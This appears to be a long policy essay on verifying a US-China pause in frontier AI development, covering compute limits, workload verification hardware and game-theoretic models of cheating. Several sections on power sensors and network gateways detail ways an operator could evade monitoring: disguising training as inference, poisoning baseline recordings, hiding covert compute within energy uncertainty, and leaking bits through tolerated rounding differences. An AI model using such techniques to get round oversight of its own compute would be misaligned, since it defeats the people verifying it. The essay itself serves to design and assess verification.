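Useful research can take very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2017. Entrants in the public training contest use eight H100s, and the draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 unregistered. At the 2024 rental price that Gundlach quotes, $3.44 an hour for an H100, the $18,000 that Claude's agents spent would rent 16 of them for about two weeks.

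But small experiments can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good in small models and fail in large ones. AI companies seem to agree that scale matters, since most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. A developer that could run only small tests would therefore waste effort on some bad ideas and overlook some good ones.

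However, the draft treaty allows more than small tests, since anyone can train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without asking. That is close to the 2023 budget in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. At that scale, their curves show the Transformer to be hundreds of times more compute-efficient than the LSTM, so an invention of similar importance would be obvious. An unregistered group of 16 H100s could run one such experiment a week.

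### Lowering the limits

Governments could lower the limit as methods improve. With a 3-fold improvement each year, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four. By then an unregistered group of chips could reach it in nine days, so the maximum size of an unregistered group would also have to fall, from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one in the third year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

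Governments would also have to agree on how fast methods were improving. Ho's range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year implies that the right limit after two years lies between 2.5 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^20 FLOP. The treaty's technical body would have some evidence, because it would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could see whether they were getting better. Benchmark scores could also help. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a statistical test of these scores usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where the pace had not changed. The test would not detect progress in models that developers kept secret.

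States could also limit the total compute a developer may use for experiments. If progress depends on scale, a tight limit would make important methods harder to find as well as less valuable. The limit would have to include the chips that run research agents, or a company could shift compute from running experiments to choosing them. It might also have to shrink over time if agents became better at making those choices. It would do little to stop researchers from testing the many ideas that need only eight chips.

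### Banning some research

Scher and colleagues would ban certain research, though they concede that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. They worry about both steady algorithmic progress, at about 3-fold a year, and sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Gundlach and colleagues put that gain at about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, which makes the danger of a jump look greater. If algorithmic progress depends on scale, steady improvement is less of a threat to a limit on compute. But Scher and colleagues also fear that a different approach to AI might need very few chips, and such an approach would still defeat the limit.

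The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover distributed training outside monitored sites and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Restricting chip improvements would slow the gains from replacing hardware. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. A government could not fund or host banned research, and nobody could legally teach or publish it.

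The American precedents are mixed. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even at a private company. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech. Biologists accepted limits more willingly in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some of the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA. But they feared what their own experiments might do, a fear many AI researchers don't have about their work.

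Governments would check the ban mainly by interviewing researchers and placing auditors in the riskiest organisations. Perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, though about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences and millions know the basics. Governments could also compare monitored training runs with the treaty's list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research, although a careful violator would keep it out of any run that inspectors could see.

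Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else. From 1994 an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so they would not sell their skills abroad. Doing the same for AI researchers would be expensive, given what they earn, but far cheaper than the data centres they use.

These checks on people made more sense when people did nearly all the research. Tracking a few thousand experts would not reveal a secret laboratory where a dozen loyal engineers supervised thousands of AI agents. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort, but they accept that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could escape attention. As agents improve, a small team will be able to do more of the work that now takes a large one.

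### Ideas that have already spread

A ban could not recall what researchers have already published. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and developers around the world have used it since. Every record in the public training contest comes with full documentation. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, DeepSeek nearly matched it within months, using less training compute. Ho thinks ordinary progress in methods explains much of this result, especially if DeepSeek also learned from other models' answers.

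Distillation of this kind can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could reproduce most of what a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can do, though the ratio may be worse for today's much broader models. The method also works across borders, because the copier needs only a large number of the original model's answers, which can be carried on a disk or sent over an ordinary internet connection.

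Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, so it is a smaller problem for a pause meant to stop the frontier from advancing than for one meant to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. It would matter more if a government secretly trained a stronger model and used it to write training data for many smaller ones, each within the legal limit and built with approved methods. Inspectors might discover this from the training data, but the draft treaty would make developers show it to them only for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

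## Checking what chips are used for without exposing secrets

To find a secret training run inside a declared data centre, inspectors have to know what its chips are computing. Chip tracing cannot reveal this, because the same chips could be used to serve customers, plan air strikes and train a forbidden model in a single day.

Workload verification aims to tell a rival what chips are used for without showing it the code, which whole-lab inspection would reveal. For a known site, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides this into three questions: whether the operator's account of its computing is true, whether the work it describes is allowed, and whether the operator has left anything out. The evidence could come from six sources. The three technical ones are security features inside chips, devices that tap network cables, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three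 are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

Whistleblowers and interviews work best against large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. As AI agents replace some of these people, the technical layers will matter more.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator would start by declaring every job its chips had done. A cloud company could work out each customer's compute use from its billing records and usage logs, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

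The inspector compares the declared jobs with the computing the site could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and its declared jobs account for 95% of the chips' time in a 30-day month. The missing 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running all month. At 30% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, those chips could perform about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24.

The operator might also invent jobs to cover time it spent on something else, so the inspector picks some of the reported jobs at random and repeats them. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspector takes one copy and the data used next, repeats the training steps, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. For inference, the inspector gives the same model the same question and compares the answers. Each additional check raises the odds of catching a false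 record.

The number of checks needed to detect false records is manageable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing this, however many records there are. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 0.1% of the computing equals the output of 100 chips, which would need about six months to reach the draft treaty's limit.

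Deciding whether two results match is harder. Chips' rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so an honest re-run may give a slightly different answer. The inspector has to allow for some difference, and a cheat can exploit that allowance. Software that makes results exactly repeatable is improving, and DeepSeek released a version in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed. An operator might also be able to fake training records that pass a partial re-run without having done the computation.

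An accurate record of computing jobs can still describe forbidden work, so someone would have to judge what each job was for. Fixed tests would reveal the least secret information, but their designers would have to foresee every kind of forbidden work. Human auditors could investigate anything odd, but they would remember what they saw. AI auditors could also investigate, and their memories could then be wiped. This makes them attractive for policing automated research, if both governments could agree on which AI auditor to use.

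### A data centre that both sides trust

Re-running a job requires the model, the data and the code, so the inspector cannot do it on ordinary computers at home without exposing them. Most proposals therefore include a small data centre that each side secures against the other. The inspecting country supplies the chips and guards them against tampering. The inspected country controls the outer room, where it blocks radio signals, searches people on their way out and limits what information leaves, ideally to "pass" or "fail".

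In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues combine such a site with simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres. They think the combination could verify rules on AI development even if training had spread to many small sites and some of the work was militarily sensitive.

An exact re-run needs the same type of chip as the original job, and the inspecting country may suspect that a rival's chips contain hidden functions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Imitating the operator's chips in software would take about 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The inspectors could instead ask the operator to convert its code to run on their own chips, but then the results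 would match only approximately. To repeat American work exactly, Chinese inspectors would need advanced Nvidia chips, which the United States restricts, so a treaty would probably have to exempt a few thousand of them.

### What power measurements reveal

Sensors outside a chip are attractive because the operator's software cannot falsify their readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Using five seconds of recording, their software could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not used to develop it. Training is recognisable because the chip's power use dips briefly when it periodically pauses its calculations to update the model's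 numbers.

The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways. Their improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to part of the model into ordinary inference. The detector caught between 48% and 88% of these recordings, depending on the model, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule to detect the dip. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a violator would need more time or more chips.

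A detector of this kind has to anticipate the disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this by recording only the permitted work and raising an alarm at anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. However, a single false alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at once, since large training runs use thousands. Kimpson tested a tiny model on one chip, and nobody has shown that the method works across a large site.

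The operator could also sabotage the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm's threshold, the monitor completely missed the hidden run that was hardest to detect. It still caught ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it with ordinary training would have thought it was working. To prevent this, someone would have to watch the chips while the inspectors made the recording.

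Power is much worse at showing how much computing a chip has done. The energy that an operation uses depends on the number format and even on the values being multiplied, and the operator controls both. It can do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on something secret. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on how much energy would allow it to hide:

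**hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation**

For example, suppose an honest operation could use anything from 1 to 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). An operator that does 10^22 operations at 1 picojoule each could use another 5 billion joules and stay within that range. If hidden operations use half a picojoule each, that is enough energy for 10^22 of them, provided the chips have time to run them.

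Based on measurements of Nvidia's A100, hidden work could reach at most 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. This worst case may not be achievable, but the researchers found a way to hide at least 41%. The limit falls to 5.9% if the inspector can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the tightest of the other restrictions studied are in place.

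Whether 5.9% is low enough depends on what the agreement bans. If the figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden share could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days but would need 2.7 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Power sensors could therefore help to enforce a ban on the largest runs, at least at sites of that size, but could not enforce the draft treaty's limit.

Power recordings can also reveal secrets. They contain no code, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a neural network's design and some of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A sensor precise enough to recognise training may also be precise enough for espionage, so the inspected country would want to control where the raw recordings go.

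### Devices on the cables

Another approach is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre in a form the inspector cannot read. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that calculates a hash of all this traffic. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. Changing a single character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes and asks the operator to send the matching data to the trusted data centre, where the chips repeat the work. If the operator sends different data, the hash won't match.

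The gateway has to stop both sides from cheating. An operator could hide messages in unused parts of data packets or in their timing, so the gateway overwrites the unused parts with random numbers that both sides help to generate and sends the packets on a fixed schedule. A passive splitter on the fibre gives the operator a copy of whatever goes to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. Neither country has to trust a processor built by the other.

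The gateway makes it hard to smuggle out the results of hidden work, but it doesn't prevent the work itself. Because re-runs have to tolerate small differences, an operator could encode about a tenth of a bit in each token its models write. A cluster of 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage. Even then, an operator could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. That is far too slow to steal a model, but it is enough to send a page of text in about three weeks, and a page might be enough to describe a better training method.

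Taps between the servers could detect hidden training as it happened. To capture all the traffic, they would have to cover the connections between neighbouring chips. These often come in the same package as the chips, so manufacturers would need to redesign that hardware. The operator would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys.

Inspectors could limit the data passing between groups of chips instead of reading it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes dividing chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Customers' questions and the model's answers would fit through the slow connections, but the updates that groups must exchange to train a large model together would not. This arrangement would need only minor changes to existing technology and would reveal almost nothing.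 It would do little to stop automated research, because AI agents could keep running experiments inside each group. Better methods of distributed training would also make it less effective.

### Security features in the chips

The most detailed evidence could come from the chips themselves. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. Confidential computing lets a program process encrypted data without revealing it to anyone else, so an inspector could run a test on a rival's model and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic.

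These certificates are only as trustworthy as the chip that produces them, and chip security has a poor record. Researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies in 2024. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules, despite its high official rating. Under a pause, the attacker would be a government that holds the chips and may control the company that designed them. Engineers often cannot repair flaws in hardware after manufacture, so a bad design may mean replacing the chips. Current versions of the technology are also better suited to checking a single chip than a whole frontier training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

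A compromise is to put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job. Operators could add it to chips they already own, and its designers could concentrate on security instead of speed.

### How long it would take to build

| Method | State of development | Estimate of time or cost |
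|---|---|---|
| Re-running declared work | Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes its pilot on one rack of H200s, which includes network taps. | Part of the five-year estimate by Harack and colleagues |
| Trusted data centre | Proposed | Part of the same five-year estimate |
| Power sensors | Experiments on single chips | Possibly one sensor for every chip, so millions |
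| Gateway that records hashes | A design and a software simulation | A small team of engineers for a few months, for a demonstration device |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Research | Under two years to design and test one version, before installation |
| Security features inside chips | On sale, but probably not secure against a state | $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s |

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify whether data centres follow rules on what they compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. The effort so far has been modest. Private funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for work on secure processors and similar devices, and announced between $2 million and $10 million for related research in 2025. Both sums are a tiny fraction of what Colossus 2 cost. The $120 billion estimate for replacing chips is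 out of date. At the same $30,000 per chip, replacing the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 would cost $600 billion.

Testing has at least become more realistic. Amodo reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

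### What an inspector learns by accident

Even perfect equipment would leave a political problem. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses a rival could exploit in a war. A state needs enough access to tell whether its rival is cheating, but too much access makes being inspected more dangerous than having no agreement.

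Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some technologies make this worse. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, so a satellite can count silos without revealing much else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and to find out which, an inspector has to look around a factory full of trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections. Negotiators worked on one for years, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls all contributed, so the technology was not the only cause.

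*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI data centres between missile silos and the fermenters used in biotechnology. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, but the work inside is as varied as in any biotechnology plant. A rival who measured a site's computing could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings serve its intelligence agencies.

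Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Suppose inspectors receive only the total computing at each site every week. Good enough analysis of these totals might show when a company will finish its next model, and a rival could store them to analyse again with future AI. The inspected country therefore releases less data. This leaves the inspectors less certain, opponents of the treaty in their own country point to the uncertainty, and their government demands more access. The inspected country then worries more about spying, and the cycle repeats.

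The two superpowers had a similar argument about nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. But no scientist had calculated how many inspections would be enough. Each government made a political choice about how much doubt and how many foreign inspectors it would accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they left underground tests out of that year's treaty.

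Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban exploited technical doubts. Exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the shock, and they argued that the whole treaty was unverifiable because such a test might escape detection. Supporters replied that the cavity would be difficult to dig in secret and that a state caught cheating would face serious consequences. An opponent of an AI treaty could use the 5.9% in the same way, and a supporter could reply that most of it would be too little for a frontier model.

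Daley describes a plausible mechanism but does not show how strong it is, and missile inspections are a counterexample. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with making the INF Treaty possible. The effect of better equipment may depend on what it reveals. With a more sensitive power sensor, an inspector learns more about compliance but also more about everything else. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues could improve the evidence of compliance while still showing the inspector only hashes. If so, Daley's cycle is more a reason to choose equipment carefully than to give up on it.

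### Revealing less and testing together

Daley proposes requiring equipment that separates the evidence of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected country check what data left the building. Cryptography can provide part of this. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without showing the data. An American company might prove that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP while revealing nothing else about it. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that an outsider can confirm what happened without learning anything about a model's weights or data.

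A proof of this kind covers only the computation the operator chose to include. The operator could prove the size of one run and do another on different chips, so inspectors would still need taps, sensors or cameras to account for the other chips. Repeated answers can also leak information through their pattern, even if each is only a yes or a no. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley notes that nobody has shown this for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state.

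Daley also wants the United States and China to test equipment together before they settle their negotiating positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear tests over two decades, and its ideas later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists also measured explosions at each other's test sites. Two decades would be too long for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. IFP recommends that Washington use its official AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

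Some of the unofficial work has begun. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve American, Chinese and other researchers. It discusses three approaches that could support one another, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Presumably, oversight includes inspectors and audits, proof includes cryptographic certificates, and infrastructure includes taps or secure chips. The paper also considers how the two countries could develop the technology in a way that both trust. It describes the methods as varying in maturity and needing more testing, and none of this commits either government.

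A joint test need not involve secrets. Engineers from both countries could attach taps and sensors to a rack running a published model, such as one of DeepSeek's, and take turns trying to hide a training run from each other.

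## What the United States and China would gain by keeping or breaking a pause

Better taps and sensors would raise the chance of detecting a violation. The chance of detection needed for a pause to hold depends on how much each government thinks it could gain by cheating and how much it fears losing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to work this out.

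### Four possible outcomes

Suppose each government decides, without knowing the other's choice, either to pause or to race. Four letters stand for what a government gets, on any scale where more is better:

| | The other pauses | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | R, the value of a mutual pause | S, the value of pausing alone |
| **It races** | T, the value of racing alone | P, the value of a mutual race |

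If T > R > P > S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing, whether the other pauses (because T is greater than R) or races (because P is greater than S). Both therefore race and get P, although both would have preferred R.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security in the AI race as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down alone always becomes less secure. The paper argues that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while losing control of AI is a distant one. But the formula has no term for an AI disaster, so in this model slowing down alone would make a state less secure however likely a disaster was.

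A lone racer might lose control of its AI, which lowers T. If T falls below R while P is still greater than S, the game becomes a stag hunt. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) retells the Rousseau story that gives the game its name. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well. If one of them chases a rabbit instead, he gets a smaller meal and the others get nothing. No hunter wants to leave as long as he trusts the others to stay. Between governments, a mutual pause is stable because neither gains by breaking it, but a mutual race is also stable because neither wants to be the only one to stop.

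### How dangerous AI must be to change the game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, calculates where one game turns into the other. If both governments pause, nothing happens, which counts as zero. The winner of a race gains W, and the loser loses the same amount. Whoever builds superintelligence has a probability q of losing control of it, which costs everyone D. A lone racer can then expect (1 − q) × W − q × D, which is worse than a mutual pause when:

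**q > W ÷ (W + D)**

If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, the game is a stag hunt only when the risk of disaster exceeds 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if the disaster would be nine times as bad, and to 1% if it would be 99 times as bad. The harm of losing to a rival doesn't affect the threshold, because a state racing alone has no rival to lose to.

Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But a commenter replied that a leader might value winning very highly, for instance because superintelligence could let people alive today live far longer. The calculation also assumes that a pause does no harm. If a pause delayed new medicines, R would be below zero and the risk would have to be higher before pausing made sense.

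Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, studied a less drastic choice. In the model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, neither country stops, and each decides whether to speed up by neglecting safety. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

**(0.5 − chance that the slower country still wins) × (prize for first − prize for second) > shared cost of a riskier AI**

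Suppose the country that comes first gets a payoff of 10, the other gets 2, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. That adds 0.2 × (10 − 2) = 1.6 to its expected payoff. If both governments expect to lose more than that from a riskier AI, they can both hold back, and neither has a reason to defect.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also concludes that a race to superintelligence resembles a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes that if it holds off, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead. It considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally bad. If avoiding those two outcomes were all that mattered, the United States should hold off whenever its own risk of losing control exceeded 20%.

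Nobody can measure that risk, so two officials who read the same intelligence could reasonably disagree about which game they are in.

### Fear of being the only one to pause

Even in a stag hunt, a government has to trust its rival. If k is the probability that the other side pauses, pausing is the better choice when:

**k ≥ (P − S) ÷ (R − T + P − S)**

Suppose a government values a mutual pause at 6 (R), racing while the other pauses at 4 (T), a mutual race at 2 (P) and pausing alone at 0 (S). It should then pause if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will. If pausing alone would mean permanent subordination, so that S is −20, that threshold rises to about 92%. A government can therefore prefer a mutual pause to every other outcome and still race because it isn't confident enough that the other will pause.

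Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and trade. An American company that builds a data centre to stay ahead of China makes China less secure in the same way, whatever the company intends.

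A state that could survive a rival's cheating has less to fear from a pause, because it can wait to see what the rival does. American officials disagreed about whether the United States was in that position when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

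Governments may also overlook the possibility of a mutual pause. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never considered what would happen if neither did. Bessent similarly overlooks a mutual pause when he argues that the United States can't pause because China won't.

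Better information about a rival does not always help. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can build AI faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

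Suppose two teams have a maximum skill of 1, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everyone's skill, the chance rises to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. If each team considers a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the risk with no information falls to zero.

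This model gives a reason to prefer equipment that shows whether a rival is complying without showing how good its AI models are. The gateway that gives inspectors only hashes would do this better than inspectors who can read a company's internal messages. The model is not an argument against monitoring a pause, because its teams have no agreement to check.

### How likely detection has to be

When T is greater than R, a pause needs some chance of detection to hold. Suppose one government keeps the pause and the other considers cheating. With probability d, the first government discovers the cheating in time and starts racing too, so the cheat gets P and also pays an extra cost c, perhaps from sanctions. Otherwise the cheat gets T. Keeping the pause pays when R is at least (1 − d) × T + d × (P − c), which means:

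**d ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P + c)**

| Case | T | R | P | c | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone brings a moderate gain | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 44% |
| Racing alone brings a decisive lead | 100 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 95% |
| Decisive lead, but a heavy penalty | 100 | 6 | 2 | 50 | 64% |
| Decisive lead, but a very valuable pause | 100 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 51% |

The top two rows have the same sensors, satellites and inspectors. They differ only in how much a state believes it would gain by breaking the pause, and detection that is good enough to deter cheating for the smaller gain is not good enough for the larger one. This is why people tend to regard verification as hopeless if they expect AI to give its first owner control of the world, but not if they expect a more ordinary advantage.

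Each government also has to guess how much the other values a lone lead. If American officials think Xi values a lone Chinese lead at 100, they will demand 95% detection, even if he values it at 10. Chinese officials have to make the same guess about Trump, whose public statements suggest that he values a lone American lead highly.

Deterring cheating also requires a lower chance of detection than reliably stopping it. In an example from the economist Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 32% chance of detection is just enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A cautious president would probably want a higher chance of detection.

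In many games, repetition makes cooperation easier, because a player who cheats in one round can expect retaliation in the next. Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most or all important mental tasks, would end the game. If AGI is probably many rounds away, the fear of retaliation and the steady profits from cautious development can keep both sides cooperating. But if AGI might arrive in the next round, there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

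### Breakout time

Detection counts towards d only if it leaves time to respond. Daley writes that finding a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The violator could keep a copy on a few hard drives, so closing the data centre would no longer undo the gain.

The usable window is the breakout time minus the time the other government needs to respond. Gan assumes that monitoring has the same chance of exposing a violation in every month. If it produces m findings a month on average and the window lasts w months, then:

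**d = 1 − e^(−m × w)**

Combining this with the first two cases above shows how quickly monitoring would have to work:

| Usable window | Average time to a finding, if T = 10 | Average time to a finding, if T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 1 month |

The average detection time can be longer than the window because some findings come early, and a 44% detection rate means that fewer than half arrive in time. If breakout takes six months and a government needs three months to convince its allies and act, the bottom row applies. If the government needs six months or more, d is zero, however good the sensors are.

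Gan calculates how long a follower six months behind would need to catch up if the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued. It would need about 12 months, because 81% of its progress came from learning what the leader had already done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. The 81% figure was not measured but comes from fitting the model to other people's estimates.

Gan assumes that a pause stops research on more capable models but lets both countries keep adding chips, so the time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks even if both sides comply. A follower that starts cheating after a year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. As this time shrinks, monitoring must become more intensive, and in Gan's example it costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit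 to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes a pause not worthwhile at any length. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls to 11 months. A pause on training would therefore probably last longer if the two governments also limited new chips.

These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumes that overtaking the stopped leader is decisive in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts and reaches AI better than top human experts first. A temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it to do something irreversible, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

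The threat to resume racing also has to be believable. In one of Gan's scenarios, a full race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, and a leader that discovered cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than race. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. This problem would be worst if the two governments disagreed about the danger, because a government that thought AI was safe could exploit a rival that was too frightened of a race to respond.

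### How large the American lead is

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Other recent estimates fall mostly within that range but disagree about the trend. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found the gap widening, but an independent index showed a steady gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that new limits on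 chip rental and distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on the test. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which DeepSeek scored 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. On the index that Tom's Hardware used a month later, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. Neither gap directly shows how many months China is behind.

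Release dates may also understate the US lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, adds about two months to the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The difference in compute is much larger. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap in compute production is wider, at about 50 to 1 according to 80,000 Hours. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Chinese executives in January described American infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger than China's.

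IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this roughly in half. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so before distillation each doubling adds about three months. By this rough measure, American developers could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead.

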